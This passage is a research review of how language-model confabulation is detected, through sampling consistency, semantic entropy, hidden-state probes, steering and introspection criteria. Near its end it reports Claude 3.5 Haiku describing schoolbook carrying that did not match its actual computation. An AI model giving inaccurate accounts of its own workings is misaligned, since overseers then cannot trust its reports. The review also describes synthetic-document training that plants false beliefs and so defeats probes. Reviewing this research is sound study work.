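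Cheaper versions replace the judging model. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), a survey, lists versions that use sentence similarity, question answering, entailment and word counts. The word-count version builds a simple model of word frequencies from the samples and measures how surprising the original response is under it. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, give the score as

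1 − exp(−average negative log probability).

The score equals one minus the geometric mean of the probabilities of the words in the response, so a mean of 0.2 gives a score of 0.8. By this formula, a high score means that the samples seldom use the response's words, although Datta and colleagues describe it as a sign of consistency.

Comparing answers by counting words treats synonyms as disagreements. *SelfCheck-Eval* reduces this problem by pooling the probabilities of words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. These vectors reflect the contexts words appear in, so "2013" and "2014" may also have similar vectors. Pooling them would hide the kind of disagreement that reveals an invented date.

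Datta and colleagues compared detectors on four open models in five languages. The models' accuracy dropped sharply in languages such as Bengali and Urdu, often several times more than the detectors' performance did. For example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County when asked in English or German, but answered "Albemarle" in Hindi and "Harbor Beach" in Bengali. Asking in a second language would have exposed the error even if every Hindi sample had said "Albemarle".

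### Asking who wrote a paper that doesn't exist

Comparing repeated answers is particularly useful for detecting invented things, because nothing fixes their details. Many documents repeat a well-known paper's author list, so training makes that list much more likely than any other. No document lists authors for a paper that nobody wrote, and its title rules out very few people. The model will usually produce a list anyway, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* links to training that rewards fluent answers over well-judged abstentions. Separate samples are likely to differ, because there is so little to favor one list over another.

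Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, turned this into a test. They asked six models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, to list existing references on 200 computer science topics. Each model produced 1,000 titles. The researchers searched the web for each exact title to check whether it was real. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99.

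The test itself used no search. The program asked the model three times, in separate sessions, who had written the work. The same model then compared the replies in pairs and estimated from 0 to 100 percent how much the names overlapped, ignoring details such as middle initials. A reply that listed no authors counted as no overlap. The title's score was the average of these estimates. For the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", one reply listed four authors and another listed three, with no names in common.

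Agrawal and colleagues compare the method to interviewing witnesses separately. An open question, such as "What was the suspect holding?", reveals more than "Was it a gun?", because witnesses can agree on "yes" without having seen anything. The sessions also have to be separate, because a model that can see its first list of authors may repeat it.

The models, including GPT-4, often gave inconsistent authors for invented titles and often named the correct authors for real works. A model would also give inconsistent authors for a real paper if it had never learned who wrote it, so inconsistent answers don't show that a work is invented.

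The choice of question matters as well. The citation to *Bourguignon* suggests a New York court, a health-care organization and the year 2014, so a model could answer questions about these consistently from the citation alone. Lee would have learned more by asking for the names of the judges or the nature of the injury.

### Asking the model whether a claim is true

A model can also judge its own answer. In the method that Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, it first generates several alternative answers. It then reads the question, the alternatives and the proposed answer, and decides whether the proposed answer is true. The score is the probability of one token:

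P(True) = p("True" | question, alternatives, proposed answer).

Farquhar and colleagues included a few solved examples in the prompt. P(True) did better on larger models, so they suggest it might become more competitive for very capable models in areas those models understand well. They add that a measure of uncertainty matters most in other areas.

If the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, a program can repeat the question and count the answers. Agrawal and colleagues asked the models ten times whether each title existed and calculated the share of replies containing "yes". They used three versions of the question because some chatbots favor one answer when a question is phrased a certain way. The first asked outright, the second explained that a language model had generated the reference, and the third also showed other references for comparison. Averaging the versions may reduce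 this bias, but if a title sounds plausible, the models may be likely to answer "yes" to all three.

A yes-or-no judgment also doesn't show what is wrong with a passage. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) test whether models can detect, locate and correct an error. They took popular answers from r/AskScience, a moderated Reddit forum, and had the model Gemma 2 alter them. It negated a statement in 527 cases and replaced a term in 474, such as changing "your DNA" to "your RNA" in a sentence about copying errors in cells. Human annotators kept only alterations that were plausible and false. In a batch of 400, slightly more than half passed.

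Locating an error means marking the right stretch of text. The benchmark scores this with the ratio

IoU = (characters in both stretches) / (characters in either stretch),

and counts a stretch as correct if the ratio is at least 0.5. This is strict for short terms. If the planted error is "your RNA" and a model marks only "RNA", the ratio is 3/8, which counts as a failure. For corrections, the model sees the error marked and has to restore the original term exactly. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had the best overall average of the nine models tested:

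| Task | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judging whether one answer contains an error | 0.67 |
| Judging an original and an altered answer side by side | 0.60 |
| Locating a negated statement | 0.66 |
| Locating a replaced term | 0.47 |
| Correcting a replaced term | 0.28 |

Random guessing would be right about half the time in the first task. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparing two answers is harder than judging one, but Gemma 3 12B's accuracy rose from 0.65 when judging one answer to 0.71 when comparing two.

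The strict scoring explains few of the failures to locate an error. Among 5,826 wrong attempts to locate replaced terms, 90.6 percent did not overlap the error by even one character. The models often marked a prominent scientific term elsewhere in the answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help. With solved examples and reasoning, Gemma 3 27B's score for judging single answers fell from 0.71 to 0.64.

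These results are less informative about confabulation than the benchmark's name suggests. The models judged mistakes that another model had planted in human writing, so their scores mostly reflect their knowledge of science. A model might do better or worse on its own inventions. The correction task also requires a right term to restore, and an invented case like *Bourguignon* has none.

### When invented answers agree

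Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with systematic errors. Taking more samples can't change this, because it improves the estimate of how the model answers without adding information about the world. If a model gives the same invented answer with probability 0.95, there is about a 60 percent chance that ten samples will all repeat it. A hundred samples would probably include some other answers, but if those agreed with each other, the entropy would still be only about 0.2 nats.

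A model may repeat the same fabrication because a name suggests certain details or because the training text contains the fabrication, as it probably does for *Bourguignon* by now. Sampling settings can also make answers agree artificially, as greedy decoding does.

A second model offers an independent check only if the two models invent different things, as they should if inventions are arbitrary. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Shared Imagination* with 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families. One model wrote a multiple-choice question about a made-up concept and specified the "correct" answer. Another model then answered the question in a new session, with the four options shuffled. One question asked which celestial event heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha in the Zorban faith, with options such as "The Eclipse of the Twin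 Moons".

The models matched the intended answer 54 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. In a second version, the question writer first composed a textbook paragraph about the concept. The average match rose to 86 percent, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph. These percentages exclude refusals. Claude 3 Opus answered 44 percent of the first kind of question and 87 percent of the second.

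Some of the agreement came from clues in the options. In the paragraph version, the intended answer was often the longest. For four open models, the researchers also picked the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as a reply to the question alone. This matched the intended answer about a third of the time in the first version and roughly half in the second, so it doesn't explain the full result. Three AI researchers who answered 340 of the questions did much worse than the models.

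Most of the older models in a follow-up test, such as GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX, scored at or just above chance. Two newer models did well even without training to follow instructions, so Zhou and colleagues suspected that the difference comes from the pretraining text.

The experiment shows that models' guesses are correlated when they choose from four options. A second model choosing the same answer from a list is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the models guessed independently. The experiment doesn't show that two models would invent the same judge for *Bourguignon*, because an open question leaves much more room for disagreement.

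Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the models recognized that the concepts were invented. They added a fifth option, that the question had no answer because the concept did not exist. In a separate test, they showed the models the invented paragraphs and asked whether each described a real concept. The models identified the paragraphs as fictional much more often than they chose the fifth option for questions based on those paragraphs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models can often recognize an invented concept when asked directly but fail to use that ability when answering questions about it. But a whole paragraph also contains more evidence of invention than a single question, which could account for part of the gap. A checker who suspects that a concept is invented should therefore ask whether it exists before asking anything else about it.

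Agreement can also increase within a single answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a preprint from July, studied long answers from Qwen3 models. A Claude model with web search labeled each claim as supported or unsupported. To score a claim, Chakrabarti took 25 other answers to the same prompt and sorted them into those that entailed the claim, those that contradicted it and those that did neither. The semantic entropy of these three groups was 28 to 34 percent lower for fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than for the first in a run:

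| Model size (parameters) | First fabrication | Following fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 |

The later fabrications were nearly four times as numerous, 10,900 against 2,858. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the 8-billion-parameter model fabricated 50 percent of claims that came after a fabrication and 29 percent of those that came after a supported claim.

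Chakrabarti's explanation is that the first fabrication becomes part of the text from which the model continues. The next words may then be easy to predict, although they rest on a false premise. To measure this, he compared the probability that the model gave each possible next token, p_M, with the probability from a larger Qwen3 model, p_O:

δ = ln p_M − ln p_O.

The average of δ over the smaller model's choices shows how far the two models differ overall, and its variance shows how unevenly they differ. Suppose the smaller model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. If the larger model does the same, the variance is 0. If the larger model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the variance is about 1.2. The smaller model's entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases, so entropy alone doesn't measure the disagreement. After a first fabrication, the rise in next-token entropy halved in less than one token,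 while the rise in disagreement took about three to five tokens to halve.

In a further experiment, Chakrabarti reduced the variance while a model was writing but kept the average of δ fixed. Across six models from three families, this lowered the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 percent, which supports the idea that the disagreement helps cause later fabrications. But the intervention required the larger model throughout, and the percentages come from the best-performing setting for each model, so they are closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary user could achieve.

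The explanation fits the lower semantic entropy less well. The 25 comparison answers were fresh responses to the original prompt and didn't continue from the first fabrication. Suppose a model invents a bakery for Ada Holt and then adds that it stood on Mill Street. The fresh answers may give her other occupations and never mention Mill Street. They would then all fall into the group that neither entails nor contradicts the claim, and the entropy would be 0. Some of the reduction may therefore occur because the comparison answers don't address the claim, rather than because the model is confident in it.

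Chakrabarti's description of semantic entropy as "blind" to the later fabrications is too strong, because the comparison includes no sound claims. He says he does not claim to outperform existing detectors. The entropy results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they may not hold for much larger ones.

Asking a separate question about each claim, as Farquhar and colleagues do, would reduce the problem of silence, but a question could presuppose another claim that needs checking. "Which street was Ada Holt's bakery on?" presupposes that she had a bakery, much as Strawson's example presupposes a king of France. If the model answers "Mill Street" every time, the consistent answers are not evidence that she had one, so a checker has to ask first, in a new session, what Ada Holt did for a living.

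## Reading a model's internal states

A probe can look for signs of invention in the hidden states a model has already computed for its first answer. This avoids the extra computation of asking the model about Ada Holt in a new session, where the reply may be another invention. Reading hidden states requires access to the network itself. Lee couldn't have done this with ChatGPT, but companies can do it with their own models, and anyone with suitable hardware can do it with an open one.

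### Training a probe

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to estimate semantic entropy from a single answer. The training has four steps:

1. For each question, have the model write one answer by greedy decoding, and save its hidden state *h* at a chosen layer and token.
2. Sample ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and compute their semantic entropy.
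3. Label the question "high" or "low", depending on whether its entropy exceeds a cutoff.
4. Fit the weights *w* and the offset *b* so that σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 for "high" questions and close to 0 for "low" ones.

The cutoff should make each group as uniform as possible. Kossen and colleagues chose the value that minimizes

Σ (H − mean of the low group)² + Σ (H − mean of the high group)²,

where *H* is a question's entropy and each sum runs over one group. If four questions have entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 2.0 nats, the cutoff falls between 0.3 and 1.6.

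After training, the probe needs only one answer from the model. The labels come from the model's own samples, so even training doesn't require looking up the right answers. An accuracy probe needs an outside source for training because it learns from answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

For short answers, the probes separated high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. These figures measure how well the probes predict semantic entropy, not how well they catch wrong answers. Probes that read the hidden state at the end of the question did only slightly worse, so a program could decline a question before the model starts to answer.

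Some of the highest scores probably reflect the type of question rather than the model's uncertainty. BioASQ, the life-science collection, contains many yes-or-no questions. Their answers can have only a few meanings, so their entropy tends to be low, and a probe can score well just by recognizing such questions. Kossen and colleagues suspected this because the AUROC for one model, Llama-2-7B, was very high even in early layers.

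They also tested the model on trivia questions with and without a passage from which it could easily get the answer. Adding the passage raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26 to 78 percent and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50 nats. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, although the probe had never been trained on questions with passages. The questions were the same, so their type can't explain the drop. The mere presence of a passage might explain it, which they could have tested by adding irrelevant passages.

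Semantic entropy is low when a model gives the same fabricated answer each time it is sampled, so even a perfect semantic entropy probe would give that answer a low score.

### Directions for familiar and unfamiliar names

Instead of choosing a property and training a probe for it, researchers can look for directions that the network already uses. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state *x* as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

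x ≈ b + Σ a(j) d(j).

Each *d(j)* is a direction, and *a(j)*, called a latent, measures how strongly that direction is present. Training keeps most latents at zero for any given token, which makes it easier to see what the active ones have in common.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then gave each latent a score:

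separation = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active).

A latent that is active on 90 percent of unknown names and 5 percent of known ones scores 0.85. To avoid a latent that works only for athletes, the researchers calculated the score separately for each of the four types of name and chose the latent whose lowest score was highest. The chosen latent in Gemma 2 2B was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the song "Turquoise Submarine". A matching latent for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine". The best latents were in the middle layers.

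The labels record whether the model could answer questions about something, not whether it exists, so a real film that Gemma knows nothing about counts as unknown. The unknown-name latents were also active more often on 283 titles of real songs released after the models' training data ended.

To find out whether these directions affect behavior, the researchers changed them while the model was running. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state:

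x_new = x + α d.

When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name direction, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Refusals fell sharply when they removed the direction from the model's weights. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it led to confabulations. For example, the steered model made up an answer about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, where the unmodified model had declined to answer. Researchers also add directions to a model's activations in concept injection, a test of models' reports about themselves.

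The way the network retrieves facts partly explains this. Components called attention heads copy information from one token to another, and some carry facts from a name to the place where the answer begins. These heads gave more weight to known names. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced that weight even for known names, so less of the stored information reached the answer.

The experiment set α so that the added vector was very large, about twice as long as the hidden state. It therefore shows what effects the direction can have, but not how much the direction affects the model in ordinary use. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

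### How a half-familiar name produces a confabulation

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a group of "can't answer" features, which are directions much like the latents above. These features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the model a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, and features for known names and known answers suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized and said it had no record of him, but it answered "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan.

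The balance can be written as a rough sum:

refusal signal = default + unfamiliarity − familiarity.

Suppose the default is 2 and the model refuses whenever the total is above 1.5. If an unfamiliar name adds 1, the total for Batkin is 3 and the model refuses. Familiarity is subtracted, so if Jordan's name has a familiarity of 3, the total is −1 and the model answers. The real network has many interacting features, but this simple sum shows where the mechanism can go wrong. A name with a familiarity of only 1 brings the total down to 1, so the model answers even if it lacks the fact that the question asks for.

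This seems to be what happened when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher:

1. The question activates the "can't answer" features by default.
2. Karpathy's name activates some of the familiarity features, though more weakly than Jordan's.
3. These suppress the "can't answer" features enough for the model to start an answer.
4. The model then has to produce a title. It links Karpathy with deep learning, so a famous paper on deep learning becomes a likely continuation.

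When researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real paper that he did not write. The model's familiarity with Karpathy was enough to make it answer, regardless of whether it knew who wrote the paper. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less familiar name, the model said that it could not name one with confidence. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features in the Karpathy question, the model eventually declined to answer that question too.

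Other interventions fit the account less well. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan, and most of the effects required much stronger changes than occur naturally. The identified features are probably only part of the mechanism.

Lee's request to ChatGPT gave a legal point but no case name. Some features that suppress refusal respond to familiar topics as well as names. If ChatGPT has a similar mechanism, its familiarity with workers' compensation law could have allowed it to answer even though it had no case to cite. This is a conjecture, because nobody has published a trace of that answer.

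Ardoin and colleagues looked for directions associated with confabulation itself. They built a data set of varied prompts about unknown entities and extracted the directions with sparse projections, a related way of breaking hidden states into a few components. Steering along these directions changed the model's behavior with little disruption to its other output. Such a direction could be more useful to a detector than an unfamiliar-name direction, which is also active when the model correctly refuses to answer.

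### Knowing the name and choosing how much to say

A model that lacks a fact could give a vaguer answer instead of refusing. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) takes this idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs but say only what they have evidence for. Someone unsure where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born could say "in Australia" rather than risk naming a state.

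Srinivas and colleagues tested whether models have the information needed to do this, using the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained these models only on a public collection of text called the Pile, so the researchers could count how often a name occurred in the training text. In a sample of names, real ones had a median of 112 to 1,989 occurrences, depending on the kind of fact, while names that another model had made up had a median of 0 to 2.

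A probe on the last token of each name then classified the name as real or made-up. For models with more than 2 billion parameters, its AUROC was above 0.9. This is direct evidence that a name's appearance in the training text can leave traces in the network that aren't visible in the printed text. But a single model, Gemma 4, wrote all the made-up names. It was instructed to write names with similar backgrounds, such as Australian-sounding ones for Peiper, but the probe may still have learned something about Gemma's style. Real names that never occur in the Pile would make a better comparison.

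A second probe read the hidden state just before the model completed a sentence such as "Allan Peiper was born in", and could predict whether the completion would be specific, like "Victoria", or generic, like "a region in his country". The models therefore had information about whether the name was familiar and how specific the next words would be. They still strongly preferred specific completions for made-up names, even when a correct generic one was available.

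Pythia models were not trained to answer users' questions or admit ignorance, so the result suggests that learning to predict text doesn't by itself teach a model to be more cautious about unfamiliar subjects. Gemma's and Claude's refusals show that later training can teach some of this caution.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes

Most of these experiments involve one name or one short answer, but a legal memo may contain dozens of names, dates and citations. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score every token as the model writes it. They focused on entities (people, organizations, places, dates and citations) because an entity occupies a definite stretch of text, so a program can check it as soon as it appears.

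The training data came from long answers that models wrote to thousands of prompts, including some about landmark court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet used web search to label each entity in the answers as supported, not supported or lacking enough information to judge. The probe learned from these labels to estimate the probability that each token belonged to a hallucinated entity.

An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. Using the maximum matters because an error may occupy only part of a stretch. If someone was born in 2003 and the answer has "born in 2002", only the last digits are wrong. The training therefore starts by penalizing errors on every token and gradually shifts to penalizing errors in the highest score:

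loss = (1 − ω) × (error over tokens) + ω × (error in each entity's highest score), with ω rising from 0 to 1.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. The AUROC rose to 0.90 when the researchers also trained LoRA adapters, which make small adjustments to the model's weights. Those adjustments can change what the model writes, so the researchers added a penalty to keep its behavior close to the original. In another experiment, they used the probe's scores to make the model abstain when the risk of hallucination was high.

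These figures depend on imperfect labels. Obeso and colleagues treated "not enough information" as hallucinated, so a real village baker who left no trace on the web would count as an invention. To test the labeling program, they planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The program caught 80.6 percent of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged entities. If these rates held for ordinary answers and 20 of every 100 entities were wrong, the program would flag about 16 of the wrong ones and 13 of the correct ones, so almost half of its "hallucinated" labels would be mistakes. A person who independently checked 50 entities agreed with the program on 84 percent of them.

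Probes trained on one model's output also detected invented entities in text from other models. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes capture general patterns of hallucination. This transfer lets other researchers reuse the labels, which are expensive to produce. But it also means that a high score needn't reveal anything about the state of the model that wrote the text. A model reading another model's citation has no access to how it was produced, so the probe can only reflect how the citation compares with the reading model's own training.

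*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes catch only shallow local patterns. It proposes small neural networks instead and reports that they detect hallucinated tokens better. But a more flexible probe can also fit accidental features of its training set more closely, so testing it on new material is even more important than it is for a linear probe.

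### Whether "neither" is a third value

A probe that can only return "true" or "false" has no suitable label for a statement about an invented city. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found that such probes often label these statements confidently as one or the other. They therefore trained a probe with three labels. Let *K* stand for the information a model retains from training. For a statement φ, the labels mean:

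- true, if P(φ | K) reaches a chosen threshold;
- false, if P(not-φ | K) reaches a chosen threshold;
- neither, if both probabilities fall short.

Nobody can compute these probabilities directly, so the researchers trained the probe on statements whose labels were known. They used real cities, drugs and words for the true and false statements, and made-up ones for "neither", as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Many earlier probes read only the last token of a statement, but the evidence may appear earlier, so this one reads every token. It combines three separate probes, one for each label. Conformal prediction then returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A set containing both "true" and "neither" means the probe could not distinguish between them.

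Across 16 open models, the researchers found a signal for "neither true nor false" that was distinct from the signals for true and false. They also found that true and false are not simply opposite ends of one direction.

The third label looks like Frege's truth-value gap, but it depends on the model's information rather than on whether a name has a referent:

| Statement and circumstances | Frege | Label based on the model's information |
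|---|---|---|
| "Bissau is in Congo", for a model that never learned about Bissau | False | Neither |
| "Staakess is located in Marbate" | No truth value | Neither |
| "*Bourguignon* was decided in 2014", for a model trained on many uncritical copies of the citation | No truth value | Possibly true |

Bissau is a real city in Guinea-Bissau, so a map can show whether the first statement is true. The model's lack of information doesn't affect the answer. In the last row, the model has plenty of support for a claim about something that doesn't exist. A "neither" label is therefore a reason to look the statement up, but it can't replace the search.

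The label may not reflect what information the model has. The "neither" statements contain strings such as "Staakess" and "candigemia" that few readers would recognize as names or words, and a probe might be responding to their unfamiliarity. If so, it might not give the same label to an invented case with an ordinary surname and a well-formed citation.

### Familiar fiction and unfamiliar inventions

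A follow-up, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), compares statements about invented things that models have probably encountered with statements about ones they probably haven't. The familiar statements come from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." The unfamiliar ones are synthetic, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." Both kinds count as "neither", even when the fiction supports the statement.

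Dies and colleagues tested how 21 open models responded when they treated some of these statements as true. In one version, they placed 100 of them before a question about an ordinary true statement, and the model had to choose whether that statement was true, false or neither. The measure was

retraction rate = (accepted statements that the model no longer labels true) / (true statements it accepted at first).

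If a model first accepts 800 true statements and then rejects 450 of them, the rate is 0.56. After a page of synthetic statements about places like Norminsk, the rate was often above 0.5. Fictional statements generally had a smaller effect. Synthetic statements were also generally more disruptive than fictional ones when the researchers retrained probes with the invented statements labeled "true".

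The control used true statements from the other two subjects, which kept the prompt's format while changing its topic, but it doesn't control for strangeness. A hundred nonsensical claims may make the model more likely to answer "neither" to whatever comes next, and a switch from "true" to "neither" counts as a retraction. The researchers also had to estimate familiarity from how widely a work of fiction has circulated, because the training texts of most of these models aren't public.

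A more direct test asks the model to complete a sentence. In Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, one version reads "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". The program compares the probabilities of the two possible continuations:

P(real) = p("real") / (p("real") + p("fictional")).

The method averages the result over several wordings. The real names included Princess Diana and penicillin, the fictional names included Harry Potter and the Millennium Falcon, and the made-up names included Tavoxidine. The models separated the groups well before any further training. In Qwen3-14B, the average P(real) was 87 percentage points higher for real names than for made-up ones.

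Nutter and colleagues then trained the models on synthetic documents, which researchers use to give a model a false belief or an odd habit so that they can study it. The documents presented invented companies and people as real, and the models came to treat them that way, as intended. But the models also became much more likely to call unrelated invented names real, a side effect the researchers named reality drift. For example, Qwen3-14B's P(real) for Harry Potter rose from 1 to 55 percent.

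The damage was smaller when the researchers used a method they call grafting, in which they trained the model from before chat training and then added the resulting change in weights to the chat model. The table gives the gap in P(real) in percentage points. For the trained models, the gap is averaged over four sets of documents.

| Model and comparison | No documents | Documents, chat model | Documents, grafted |
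|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, real minus made-up | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, real minus fictional | 84.8 | 38.6 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, real minus made-up | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, real minus fictional | 86.5 | 50.3 | 81.2 |

The researchers trained linear probes on unrelated factual statements and applied them to statements that something exists. In the unmodified Qwen model, the probes gave real names an average probability of 76 percent and made-up names 45 percent. After document training on the chat model, the figures were 60 and 50 percent. The gap narrowed mostly because real names came to look less real. It also narrowed in the sentence-completion test, but there because made-up names came to look more real. A single threshold on either score would therefore make different mistakes after such training.

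In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used the same sentence-completion test with 24 names in each group. Training a separate Qwen3-8B model on documents about each false fact again weakened the separation. They then trained one model on documents written as if thousands of false facts were true, with the relevant fact placed before each document. This model kept most of the original separation, perhaps because it had learned to rely on whatever fact was in the prompt rather than to accept invented things generally.

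Researchers translated hidden states from a model's middle layers into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up. When the prompt contained a false claim, these words were common in the original model. In a model trained on documents asserting that claim, they were no more common than when it recalled true facts. A detector that relied on these words would miss a false claim that the model had learned in training.

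### Whether the signals track truth

These results support a serious objection to detection from hidden states. The signals may track how familiar a name is, or what type of question the user asked, and indicate truth only when it coincides with one of these. Most of the tests above can't separate these from truth. For example, Princess Diana is both real and famous, and Tavoxidine is neither. An obscure real decision, or the fabricated but now well-known *Bourguignon*, would be a harder test.

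Probes that track accidental features of their training set should fail on new material, and many do. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that common probes did not give a reliable direction for truth that transferred, and that in some settings they did worse than asking the model. In Obeso and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on short answers did worse on long text than probes trained on long text. Probes trained on long text worked well on short answers, so the variety of the training material seems to matter.

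How well a probe works on unfamiliar questions depends partly on what it is trained to predict. Semantic entropy probes and accuracy probes detected wrong answers about equally well on questions like those used in training. On question collections left out of training, the semantic entropy probes had an average AUROC 2 to 11 points higher (on a scale of 100), depending on the model and the length of the answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that an accuracy probe may learn which subjects a model is good at, which doesn't help with a new subject. Uncertainty is a property of the model itself, so its traces may look more alike across subjects. The semantic entropy probes still did not perform as well as sampling ten answers, which takes more computation.

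Some results are hard to explain by name familiarity alone. Obeso and colleagues' probes, trained only on entities, also detected wrong answers to mathematical problems, which usually contain no unfamiliar names. Nutter and colleagues trained probes on unrelated facts, and these still separated real things from fictional ones with an AUROC of 0.84 in the unmodified models. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) changed the information in the prompt. Misleading information often made models confidently wrong, so token probabilities were a poor warning of errors. A probe that combined the hidden states of tokens selected by the model's uncertainty at each one improved detection.

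Another version of the objection is that a probe may detect something the model never uses. The steering experiments address this for the unknown-name direction, since changing it changed whether Gemma refused. But a direction can control refusal without tracking truth, as the Karpathy example shows.

A defender can also accept that the signal is familiarity and argue that it is still useful. An invented citation will usually be unfamiliar, and a lawyer who receives a warning can look the case up, losing only a few minutes if the alarm is false. This argument holds for triage, provided that nobody treats the absence of a warning as confirmation. It fails for fabrications that have entered the training text, and false alarms would burden anyone who works mainly with obscure but real sources, such as a local historian.

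A better test would vary existence and familiarity independently. Researchers could collect real court decisions, some widely cited and some almost never cited, then add well-known fabrications and newly invented decisions with equally ordinary names. A probe for familiarity would group the obscure decisions with the new inventions, and the fabricated *Bourguignon* with the landmark cases. A probe for existence would have to separate *Bourguignon* from the landmark cases, which might be possible if the model had learned from news reports that the case was made up. No probe could distinguish an invented decision from a real one that the model had learned nothing about in training.

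## Claims a model makes about itself

If a model claims that it carried the one while adding two numbers, the referent is inside the network, whereas hidden states can hold only traces of something external, such as a court case. Researchers can check some of a model's claims about itself, such as how many layers it has, against published documents. Those documents don't record what the network computed on a particular occasion, but a researcher with access to the network may be able to find out.

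### Confident reasons that are wrong

People often misreport the causes of their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 percent chose the one on the far right and 12 percent the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

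Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgments and name plausible ones instead. Their best evidence was that observers who knew only the situation tended to name the same causes as the participants did, which suggests that the participants were also guessing from general knowledge. The stocking study is less clear, because position may have made the last pair seem better, so a shopper who praised its feel may have described a real impression without knowing what caused it.

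The Anthropic researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals in 2025 also found that the model's explanation of its arithmetic did not match its computation. To add 36 and 59, the network used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum had to end in 5. Together they gave the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

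The schoolbook method does give 95, so only the claim that the model used it is wrong. The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, and learned to add by predicting answers. Nothing in that training required the explanation to match the calculation. Anthropic traced the calculation using a simplified substitute for parts of the network, so it could in principle have missed a carrying step.

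### Four criteria for introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four criteria that a model's description of its internal state must meet to count as introspective. The table pairs each criterion with a description that fails it.

| Criterion | Requirement | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | The description is true of the state | Claude's claim that it carried the 1 |
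| **Grounding** | The description depends causally on the state, and would change if the state did | "I am a transformer-based language model", learned in training |
| **Internality** | The influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written | A model infers from its own odd replies that someone has manipulated it |
| **Metacognitive representation** | The network registers the state as its own before putting it into words | A stimulus makes "love" the likeliest next word, so the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love" |

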